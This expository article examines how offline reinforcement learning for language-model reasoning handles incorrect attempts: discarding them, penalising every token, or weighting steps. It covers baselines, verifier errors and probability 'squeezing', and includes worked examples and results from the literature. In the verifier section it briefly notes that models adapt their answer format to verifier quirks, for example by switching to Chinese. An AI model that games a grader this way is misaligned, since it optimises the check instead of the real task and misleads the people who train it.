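# Incorrect Attempts in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model Reasoning: Discarding, Penalising or Partly Keeping Them

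## How a language model learns from its own graded attempts

Offline reinforcement learning improves a language model using a fixed collection of graded solutions. For reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, the model often writes these solutions itself, several for each problem. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the solutions that pass more likely. Many solutions end in a wrong answer, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. Some methods discard them, some make every word in them less likely, and others try to keep the parts that were right.

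### Tokens, attempts and the verifier

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the problem and on everything written so far, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning calls the model, seen this way, a *policy*. One complete solution, reasoning and final answer included, is an *attempt* (papers also use "rollout", "trajectory", "response" and "sample"). The probability of an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

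$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The product shrinks fast as tokens are added. If each of 10,000 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole attempt has a probability of about $10^{-458}$. Training therefore uses the logarithm of the product, which is a sum with one term per token. Each token can then also have its own weight in the sum.

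Ten thousand tokens is an ordinary length for an attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a range from about 500 tokens for grade-school problems to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

When an attempt ends, a *verifier* grades it. In mathematics, the verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common arrangement in which the model must put its answer in a set format, such as a box, so that the program can find it. For code, the verifier runs tests. In the simplest scheme, the verifier returns a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

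An attempt with reward 0 is an *incorrect attempt*, however good its steps are. A correct grade can also mislead, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. For that reason, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) left multiple-choice and true/false questions out of their training data in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*.

### The update

The aim of training is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, where the sum runs over all possible attempts. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of this average is

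$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is again an average over the policy's own attempts, so we can estimate it from a few sampled attempts. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of attempt $y$ fastest. Training adds up these directions, each multiplied by a weight. A positive weight makes the attempt more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

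With rewards of 0 and 1 no weight is ever negative. Negative weights appear once the method subtracts a *baseline* from the reward, and the difference between reward and baseline is the *advantage*. The subtraction is legitimate because the policy's probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

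Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the attempt therefore leaves the average update unchanged but reduces noise. As Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the model then changes only when an attempt scores above or below the baseline.

The usual reference level is the mean reward of all attempts at the same problem. With that choice, and $K$ attempts per problem, the update takes the form that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*:

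$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_t (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The update moves the parameters a small distance along $g$. Each attempt has a single advantage, $r_i - \bar r$, so every token in it gets the same weight, from the first line of the reasoning to the final answer.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. The model makes eight attempts and gets two right, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$, and each incorrect one has an advantage of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$.

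The two correct attempts each get an upward push of 0.75 and the six incorrect ones each get a downward push of 0.25, so the pushes total 1.5 in each direction. The totals are equal at any success rate. When a fraction $p$ of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of $1-p$ and each incorrect one has an advantage of $-p$, and these sum to zero over the group. If all eight attempts had the same result, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing.

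Other ways of calculating the advantage mainly change the scale of these numbers. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) starts from a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the others and would give about +0.86 and −0.29 here. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, divides the original advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. In both cases, a correct attempt still counts three times as much as an incorrect one.

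Length can upset the balance because the update above has one term per token and incorrect attempts are often longer than correct ones. If the six incorrect attempts had 12,000 tokens each and the two correct ones had 6,000 each, the negative token weights would add up to twice the positive ones. Some methods restore the balance by dividing each attempt's sum by its length.

### Fresh, old and fixed data

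The derivation of the update assumed that the attempts come from the policy being trained. Training is *on-policy* when this holds. The current model generates a batch of attempts, the verifier grades them, the model is updated once, and the updated model generates the next batch. *Off-policy* training uses attempts from another model or from an older version of the same one. The policy that generated the attempts is called the *behaviour policy*. *Offline* training is the extreme case, in which the set of attempts stays fixed throughout training.

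Many training schedules fall between fully online and purely offline. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) compares two schedules for 4,096 updates. The standard schedule generates new attempts every four updates, for a total of 1,024 rounds, while the paper's own schedule generates them in bulk, in four rounds. A purely offline run has one round. The behaviour policy need not be a language model. Anand and colleagues train on CodeNet, a collection of programs with recorded test outcomes, and treat the programs as human-written.

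Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the formula no longer gives the gradient of the average reward when it is applied to old attempts, sampled from a behaviour policy $\mu$ instead of the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The standard correction multiplies each attempt's weight by its *importance ratio*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \mu(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of the attempt under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Because this ratio is a product over thousands of tokens, it can become extremely large or close to zero as the attempt gets longer, so practical methods mostly use a per-token approximation or leave the ratio out. Another common safeguard is *KL regularisation*, a term in the objective that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

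Using old data also changes the role of the baseline. The proof that the baseline drops out relies on averaging over the policy's own attempts, and under $\mu$ the baseline term need not average to zero. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the baseline affects only the noise on-policy, but off-policy it also affects which policy training ends up with. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 makes the model imitate the correct attempts and ignore the rest, while a baseline of 1 makes it learn only from the incorrect ones. The weight on incorrect attempts therefore helps determine the final model when the data are old, whereas it mostly affects efficiency when the data are fresh.

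Training on stored attempts does no harm at first if the model generated them itself, because the policy being trained is identical to the behaviour policy (the one that generated the attempts) and the first update is on-policy. The two policies differ more with each later update.

### Why train on stored attempts at all

The main reason is the time it takes to generate attempts. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can train on all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements of the share of a training step spent on generation when training waits for generation to finish: roughly 70%, 85%, and over 90% for long outputs. The paper's own figures are lower, at 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning.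 Generation thus tends to take a larger share when attempts are longer.

Large training runs can also devote more hardware to generating attempts than to training on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with capacity for up to 1,920 GPUs for training and more than four times as many, 8,576, for generation. A few very long attempts can also delay a whole batch. DeepSeek treats this as a major bottleneck in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and now generates attempts asynchronously for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. Asynchronous generation lets attempts from older versions of the model enter later updates, so even developers who keep generating new attempts train partly off-policy. Grading can be slow as well, and Arnal and colleagues mention settings where a reward takes minutes or hours to arrive.

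Reusing old attempts reduces the need to generate new ones, as *ReFlow* (2026) points out, but it makes the training data staler and less varied. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* treats this as a trade-off between compute, staleness and variety, and concludes that strictly on-policy sampling is suboptimal when generation takes a lot of compute.

Using a fixed store of attempts separates generation from training completely. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who trained the mathematics model *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* this way, say that generation can run on whatever machines are free, without repeatedly sending them new parameters. They add that developers can train on the same attempts many times to compare loss functions or learning rates.

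Lu and colleagues also warn that the best stored attempts limit what the model can learn and that the policy drifts away from the data. They expect the drift to matter less for a model that is already strong, because reinforcement learning would then change only a small part of it. Arnal and colleagues are more wary about failures, because they think a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it might never have made itself.

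When a model learns from a fixed set of attempts, discarding the incorrect ones can remove much of the training data. Of the 30,215 attempts that Lu and colleagues kept for training, 15,703 were incorrect.

### Three weights for an incorrect attempt

One of the six incorrect attempts in the example correctly counts the even numbers below 1,000 (499), the multiples of 5 (199) and the multiples of 10 (99). It then subtracts all three counts from 999 and answers 202. The first two counts both include the multiples of 10, so it should have added the 99 back, giving $999 - 499 - 199 + 99 = 400$. The verifier returns 0 for the whole attempt, even though the first three steps are correct.

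Deciding which steps caused the success or failure of an attempt is the problem of *credit assignment*. The treatments of incorrect attempts differ in how they answer it, and all of them fit the same update with a weight $w_{i,t}$ for each token:

$$g = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sum_t w_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

| Treatment | Tokens of correct attempts | Correct steps in incorrect attempts | Wrong steps in incorrect attempts |
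|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Step-dependent weight | +0.75 | −0.25 × β | −0.25 |

The first row is, up to scale, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), which imitates the correct attempts with a weight of 1. The second row is the plain update above. The third follows Yang and colleagues and uses a factor β between −1 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives the uniform penalty again, β = 0 gives the correct steps no weight, and a negative β makes them more likely.

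The rows come apart most clearly on steps that several attempts share. Suppose all eight attempts open with the same correct count of the even numbers, word for word. Under the uniform penalty the pushes on that step cancel, $2 \times 0.75 - 6 \times 0.25 = 0$, and no harm comes to it. Now suppose two of the incorrect attempts, and no correct one, take a better route. They notice that exactly four of every ten consecutive integers qualify, those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and then slip in the multiplication. The uniform penalty pushes this good idea down with a total weight of −0.5. Discarding gives it 0, and a step-dependent weight gives it anything from −0.5 to +0.5, depending on β. The uniform penalty is hardest on correct steps that happen to occur mainly in failures. (Real attempts seldom share text word for word, so the cancellation is rougher in practice.)

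On-policy training can correct such accidents. If the idea about last digits is good, some later attempts will use it and multiply correctly, and over many samples the updates will favour it on average. A fixed dataset doesn't include those later attempts, so each further pass applies the same negative weight to the same sentences.

Discarding avoids this damage, but then nothing directly corrects the mistaken subtraction. Step-dependent weights could in principle correct the subtraction without penalising the counts, but they require some way to tell the two apart, and a judge of steps costs money and makes errors. They can also reduce the total downward push, which confounds comparisons. If three quarters of the tokens in each incorrect attempt belong to correct steps and β is 0, the total falls from 1.5 to about 0.375, counting each attempt by the average weight of its tokens. A method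 that does better with step-dependent weights may do so because it spares the correct steps or simply because it penalises less.

More sampling could resolve much of this when fresh data is available, but with fixed data the choice of weights has to resolve it instead. We therefore need to know what each choice gains from the incorrect attempts and what it loses.

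## Discarding incorrect attempts

The simplest way to handle an incorrect attempt is to leave it out of training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples several attempts at each problem, grades them with the verifier, and trains the model to imitate only the correct ones. Of the eight attempts at the counting problem, RFT keeps two and discards six, including the one that went wrong only in its final subtraction.

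### Sample, grade, keep, imitate

The method goes back to STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), in which the model wrote one attempt per problem, always taking the most likely next token, and was trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), STaR restarted from the original pretrained model in every round and included the answer in the prompt for difficult problems so that the model could reason towards it. RFT followed in 2023, when Yuan and colleagues sampled correct solutions from already fine-tuned models and added them to the fine-tuning data. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes two later versions that work in rounds. ReST alternates between sampling from the current model and improving it offline on those samples, and ReST-EM repeats sampling, filtering by a pass/fail grade and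 fine-tuning.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. *BRiTE* (2025) treats the whole family as forms of this method, where the hidden part is the reasoning that leads from a problem to its answer. Sampling attempts and keeping the correct ones shows which reasoning tends to lead to the correct answer, and fine-tuning then makes that reasoning more likely.

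RFT is also what the policy-gradient update becomes with rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0, since each attempt's weight is then simply its reward:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the correct attempts. If the rewards are +1 and −1 instead, the baseline has to be −1 to discard the incorrect attempts, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. In general, a baseline equal to the lowest reward gives zero weight to the attempts that receive that reward.

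Like any choice of baseline, this one affects only how efficiently the model learns when attempts are sampled from the current model, but with stored attempts it also changes what the model learns.

### Why imitation is stable

Over a large store of attempts at one problem, written by the behaviour policy $\mu$, RFT maximises

$$J_+(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

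The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so $J_+$ cannot exceed zero. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the method's stability to this upper bound. As the model learns to match the correct attempts, the updates cancel on average and training settles. A penalty has no upper bound, because $-\log \pi$ grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The policy that maximises $J_+$ is the behaviour policy with its incorrect attempts removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one: $\mu^+(y \mid x) = \mu(y \mid x)/p$ for correct attempts, where $p$ is the success rate. If the behaviour policy solved a problem by one route twice as often as by another, the trained model should do so too. The distance from this target to the behaviour policy has a simple form:

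$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+ \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu^+(y \mid x) \log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)/p}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

At a success rate of 25%, this is about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the entire attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. The change RFT requires is therefore small. Le Roux and colleagues consider this a drawback as well as a safeguard, because the model can make only limited progress before it needs new attempts.

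A real dataset contains only a few attempts per problem, not the full distribution, so a model maximises the objective by reproducing those particular texts. Training for many passes over them can therefore cause overfitting, even though the objective is bounded.

### What the failures would have added

Deleting failed attempts wastes the computation used to generate them, and most of that waste is on hard problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, the task was to filter and transform a range of integers in a few steps and report a single number, such as a count or a median. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 attempts at each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all, and RFT could use 7,961 of them. The 34 hardest problems supplied 595 of these, about 7%, and five problems supplied none.

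RFT also puts much of its training weight on problems that the model can already solve. With eight attempts per problem, it gives a total weight of 8 to a problem with eight correct attempts and 2 to a problem with two. Under the mean baseline, the upward pushes for the same problems total 0 and 1.5. Limiting the number of correct attempts per problem is an easy remedy and can help a great deal. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to judge code, used fresh attempts throughout and reported a score of 51.2 when imitating every correct attempt and 67.2 when keeping at most five per group.

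Le Roux and colleagues directly tested how much incorrect attempts contribute to training. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 attempts at each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then trained the model for one pass, either on all attempts or on only the correct ones. Correct attempts had the same weight in both runs. The run with all attempts also penalised the incorrect ones using TOPR, a rule that weakens the penalty on an attempt as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

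The positives-only run was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than the run trained on all attempts. The gap came from test problems that the model rarely solved. Training on all attempts left fewer problems with no correct solution and fewer with only one to four. It also made majority voting over several attempts more reliable. About a third of the stored attempts were incorrect, so the positives-only run trained on less data, which may explain some of the gap. In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence against discarding failures, Le Roux and colleagues varied the effective share of correct attempts in the training signal from 1% to 100%, where 100% means discarding all failures. Accuracy was highest at 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%.

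Chaudhry's results show that discarding falls short in the same cases. The table shows accuracy after training on the 100 mixed problems. For comparison, it includes GRPO, which generates new attempts at every step.

| Training | All 300 test problems | 100 hardest test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| RFT | 69.6% | 23.3–29.7% (range over three training sets) |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 58.0% |

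GRPO's lead over RFT does not isolate the value of incorrect attempts, because GRPO also sampled from an improving model. Chaudhry tried to separate the two effects on the 73 problems that the untrained model solved sometimes but not always. GRPO led RFT by 10.9 points on these problems, and repeating RFT for three rounds, with new attempts each time, closed 3.2 points of the gap. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of learning from failures, refreshing the attempts 300 times instead of three, using a higher learning rate and sampling more attempts. Chaudhry's RFT also did not limit the number of correct attempts per problem, so a version with a limit might have come closer to GRPO.

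### The case for discarding

Discarding does much better with fresh attempts. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four attempts per problem from the current model. They call RFT in this setting RAFT. A variant, RAFT++, adds importance ratios and *clipping*, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value under the model that generated the token. The scores are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks.

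| Method | Treatment of incorrect attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discards all | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discards all | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | Penalises all | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Penalises those at problems with at least one success | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Same as GRPO, without its normalisation | 56.4 | 28.5 |

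RAFT++'s final scores were within a point of GRPO's on both models. RAFT++ learned faster at first, and GRPO overtook it only after RAFT++'s attempts had become less varied. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a signal for penalising a whole attempt.

They then asked why GRPO does better than plain REINFORCE, and traced most of the difference to problems where every attempt fails. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of every attempt at such a problem and has no correct attempt to make more likely. Removing these problems gave REINFORCE its largest improvement, whereas removing problems with only correct attempts did little. GRPO removes both kinds automatically, because every attempt at them has an advantage of zero.

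Subtracting the mean reward, one of the variants, also gives a weight of zero to every problem with only incorrect attempts. Yet Xiong and colleagues report that this change alone did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point, so the filtering is probably only part of the explanation. Their findings also support a narrower rule than RFT's. Their best method, Reinforce-Rej, drops problems where the attempts all failed or all succeeded, but still penalises incorrect attempts at the others.

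Some training recipes have since begun dropping unsolved problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, removes problems that the current model never solves, as well as those it solves more than 80% of the time.

Other work from 2026 is less favourable to discarding all failures. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. For the models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT and a version of GRPO without negative advantages averaged within two points of full GRPO across five English mathematics benchmarks. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, full GRPO raised the average from 19.8 to 25.6, while the version without negative advantages lowered it to 17.0 and RAFT lowered it to 8.7.

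The setup weakens that last result as evidence against discarding. This version of RAFT imitates the highest-scoring attempt at each problem, so it imitates a wrong attempt when all eight fail. The reward also included 0.1 points for correct formatting, so a wrong but correctly formatted attempt could earn a positive advantage in a group of badly formatted ones. Both supposedly positive-only methods could therefore imitate mistakes, and the weakest model would have produced the most mistakes.

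### Discarding only the surplus

Yao and colleagues tested a compromise, RED-DROP. If a problem has more incorrect attempts than correct ones, RED-DROP deletes incorrect attempts at random until the numbers match, then recalculates the advantages. In the counting example, it would keep both correct attempts and two of the six incorrect ones. The mean reward becomes 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each remaining incorrect one has −0.5. The upward and downward pushes still balance, at 1.0 each instead of 1.5, but the four deleted attempts are not penalised.

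RED-DROP, which deletes attempts according to their reward, was motivated by an observation from Kimi-Researcher's developers that negative gradients make a model's outputs more likely to lose their variety. Deleting attempts this way breaks the usual derivation of the policy gradient, even with fresh data. Yao and colleagues justify this deletion by deriving the update without assuming that the attempts come from the current policy, which leaves the trainer free to choose the mix of data. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, RED-DROP did about as well as REINFORCE with a wide clipping range, on both fresh and older attempts.

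The deletion is random, so it doesn't protect good steps in particular. Each of the two attempts that found the route through last digits has the same two-in-three chance of avoiding the penalty as an attempt that is wrong from the first line. If RED-DROP keeps one of those two, its penalty doubles from −0.25 to −0.5.

An equal mix of correct and incorrect attempts is not clearly the best either. Le Roux and colleagues tested "Anna Karenina sampling", named after Tolstoy's line that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. From 64 attempts at each problem, they kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen incorrect ones. This reached 79.6% on GSM8K, against 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH benchmark, where correct attempts were scarce. These runs used TOPR to limit the penalties, which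 probably matters because there is less reason to discard incorrect attempts when they can be penalised safely.

### When the verifier is wrong

Now suppose the verifier wrongly fails a third attempt at the counting problem, which reached 400 but wrote it in a form the verifier didn't recognise. Graded correctly, it would have been one of three passes in eight attempts, with an advantage of $1 - 0.375 = +0.625$. RFT gives it 0 and loses a good example. The uniform penalty gives it −0.25 and trains the model away from a correct solution.

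Verifier errors are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject roughly 7–14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject about half of correct answers. Error rates also depend heavily on configuration. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

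The survey also reports results for TinyV, a small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based verifier. Of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The share of correct answers that the verifier rejects can be much lower. Correcting these errors raised accuracy after training from 51.82 to 54.46. This gain combines the effects of recovering lost examples and removing unjust penalties, so it doesn't show which matters more.

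With fresh attempts, random errors do less damage than the example suggests. Let $\rho^-$ be the rate at which the verifier rejects correct attempts and $\rho^+$ the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. An attempt whose true reward is $r^*$ then receives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The baseline removes the constant $\rho^+$, and the remaining signal shrinks by a fixed factor. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct attempts at random and accepts no incorrect ones, the learning signal is 10% weaker but keeps its direction, because similar attempts are accepted later. A fixed dataset has no later attempts to correct these errors. Under RFT, however, the errors only reduce the amount of data, and the remaining attempts are still a representative sample of the correct ones. Unreliable rejections are therefore a stronger reason to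 discard rejected attempts offline than online.

Verifier errors are seldom random. In one study, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. RFT would therefore lose correct responses to hard problems, which are already scarce in its training data. When errors depend on the format of a response, the model learns to change its format, whether the trainer discards, penalises or partly keeps the rejected attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

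Attempts cut off by the length limit are also doubtful failures, since they might have gone on to succeed. *Rufus-Air* excludes them from the loss, even though they grow from about 3% of attempts to 15–20% as responses lengthen. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that excluding them helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

### When only rejections can be trusted

RFT depends entirely on the grade "correct", which is less reliable than "incorrect" for some tasks. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance using attempts by Qwen3-4B.

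| Benchmark | Check | Rejected attempts that were truly wrong | Accepted attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Logical constraints | 100% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks itself | 95.8% | 46.3% |

On TACO, nearly two thirds of the accepted attempts that RFT would imitate are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which never imitates accepted attempts and only makes rejected ones less likely. It multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that were accepted, so a problem with no accepted attempts contributes nothing. If two of eight attempts are accepted, each of the six rejected ones starts with a weight of −0.25. The mean baseline gives rejected attempts the same weight, but also makes accepted ones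 more likely.

The penalty also fades as it takes effect. Its strength is multiplied by

$$\frac{2}{1 + \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the penalty fades. The factor is 1 while the two models agree. With $\kappa = 1$, it drops to about 0.18 once the attempt is ten times less likely than under the reference model.

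NOPO's advantage depends on how many attempts are allowed per problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On CodeContests with a single attempt, NOPO scored 26.9%, compared with 25.0% for the untrained model and 37.2% for GRPO, even though GRPO treated every accepted attempt as correct. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 51.1% for the untrained model and 48.5% for GRPO.

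These experiments used fresh attempts and needed a check that catches enough mistakes. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B flagged only 8.8% of its own wrong answers, and this was the only one of ten cases in which NOPO did not have the best pass@16.

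## Penalising every token of an incorrect attempt

NOPO makes rejected attempts less likely but does not specify what should become more likely instead. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so any probability a penalty takes from one token goes to others, which may be no better. This applies to every method that penalises incorrect attempts, including those that also imitate correct ones.

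### Where the lost probability goes

At each position the model computes a score $z_v$, called a *logit*, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose an incorrect attempt contains token $y$ at this position. The derivative of $\log \pi_y$ with respect to $z_v$ is $\mathbb{1}[v=y] - \pi_v$, where the first term is 1 for $y$ itself and 0 for every other token. A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction, so with a step of size $\eta$ they change by

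$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(\pi_v - \mathbb{1}[v=y])$$

The logit of the penalised token falls by $\eta(1-\pi_y)$. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

If three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, penalising the first with a step of size one changes their logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. We get the new probabilities by multiplying each old one by $e$ to the power of the change in its logit, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

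| Penalised token | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Penalising the most likely token spreads probability over the alternatives, whereas penalising the third token concentrates probability on the most likely one. The third token loses 0.07 and the second drops from 0.30 to 0.26, so the most likely token gains 0.11. If the second token is the right one, penalising a wrong token has made the right one less likely.

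For small steps, the relative change in the probability of an unpenalised token $v$ is $\eta\,(\pi_v + \pi_y - C)$, where $C = \sum_u \pi_u^2$. In the example, $C$ is 0.46, and for the second token $0.3 + 0.1 - 0.46$ is negative, so that token's probability falls. The most likely token always gains probability when the penalty falls on another token, because $C$ can't exceed the largest probability. If the model is already confident, $C$ is close to one, and a penalty on an unlikely token lowers the probability of nearly every token except the most likely one.

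Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used it to explain a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. When DPO runs for too long on another model's answers, even the preferred answers become less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole attempts, where penalising unlikely attempts concentrates probability on the most likely one. For models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose loss is already small but whose downward gradient stays disproportionately large.

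Sampling fresh attempts from the current model offers some protection. The model samples the first token in the example six times as often as the third, so penalties flatten the distribution more often than they sharpen it. If failure did not depend on the choice of token, the changes would cancel exactly on average, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the average update. On average, then, only tokens that lead to failure more often than the others lose probability. The cancellation depends on this sampling, so it weakens when training reuses stored attempts.

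### Correct steps that several attempts share

Giving every token in an attempt the same weight doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from the rest, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out for GRPO. But an update combines many attempts, and the same step may appear in both correct and incorrect ones, so the update's net effect on that step can differ from the step's weight in any one attempt.

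Let $p$ be the success rate over all attempts at a problem. Suppose $n$ of the attempts contain a certain step, word for word, and a fraction $s$ of those $n$ succeed. Each success contributes $1-p$ and each failure $-p$, so the net weight on the step is

$$n s\,(1-p) - n(1-s)\,p = n\,(s-p)$$

The sign depends only on whether attempts containing the step succeed more often than attempts in general, not on whether the step is correct.

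In the counting problem, $p$ is 0.25, and the count of even numbers that opens all eight attempts again gets a net weight of zero. Suppose five attempts correctly state that there are 199 multiples of 5 below 1,000, but only one of the five reaches the right answer. (The other successful attempt starts from the 500 odd numbers and removes the 100 that are multiples of 5.) The count of 199 then gets a net weight of $5 \times (0.2 - 0.25) = -0.25$. Training suppresses this correct step because four of the five attempts that used it went wrong later.

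This is sometimes justified. When attempts are fresh, a step whose average weight is negative precedes failure more often than usual, and avoiding it raises the current model's reward. But the fault may lie in a later subtraction that the model could learn to do properly, and then it would be better to fix the subtraction than to avoid the step. Five attempts are also very few to judge a step by. If one of the four failures had ended correctly, the success rate would have been 0.375 and the weight on the same step would have been $5 \times (0.4 - 0.375) = +0.125$.

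Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, looked for this cancellation in real training. They measured every token's probability before and after single GRPO updates and found that nearly half of the probabilities moved against the sign of the attempt's advantage. The proportions of tokens that became more and less likely were almost the same in correct and incorrect attempts. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct attempts alone, which suggests that interaction between the two groups causes it.

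Their explanation uses a first-order formula for the change in the log-probability of token $j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k} A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k \rangle$$

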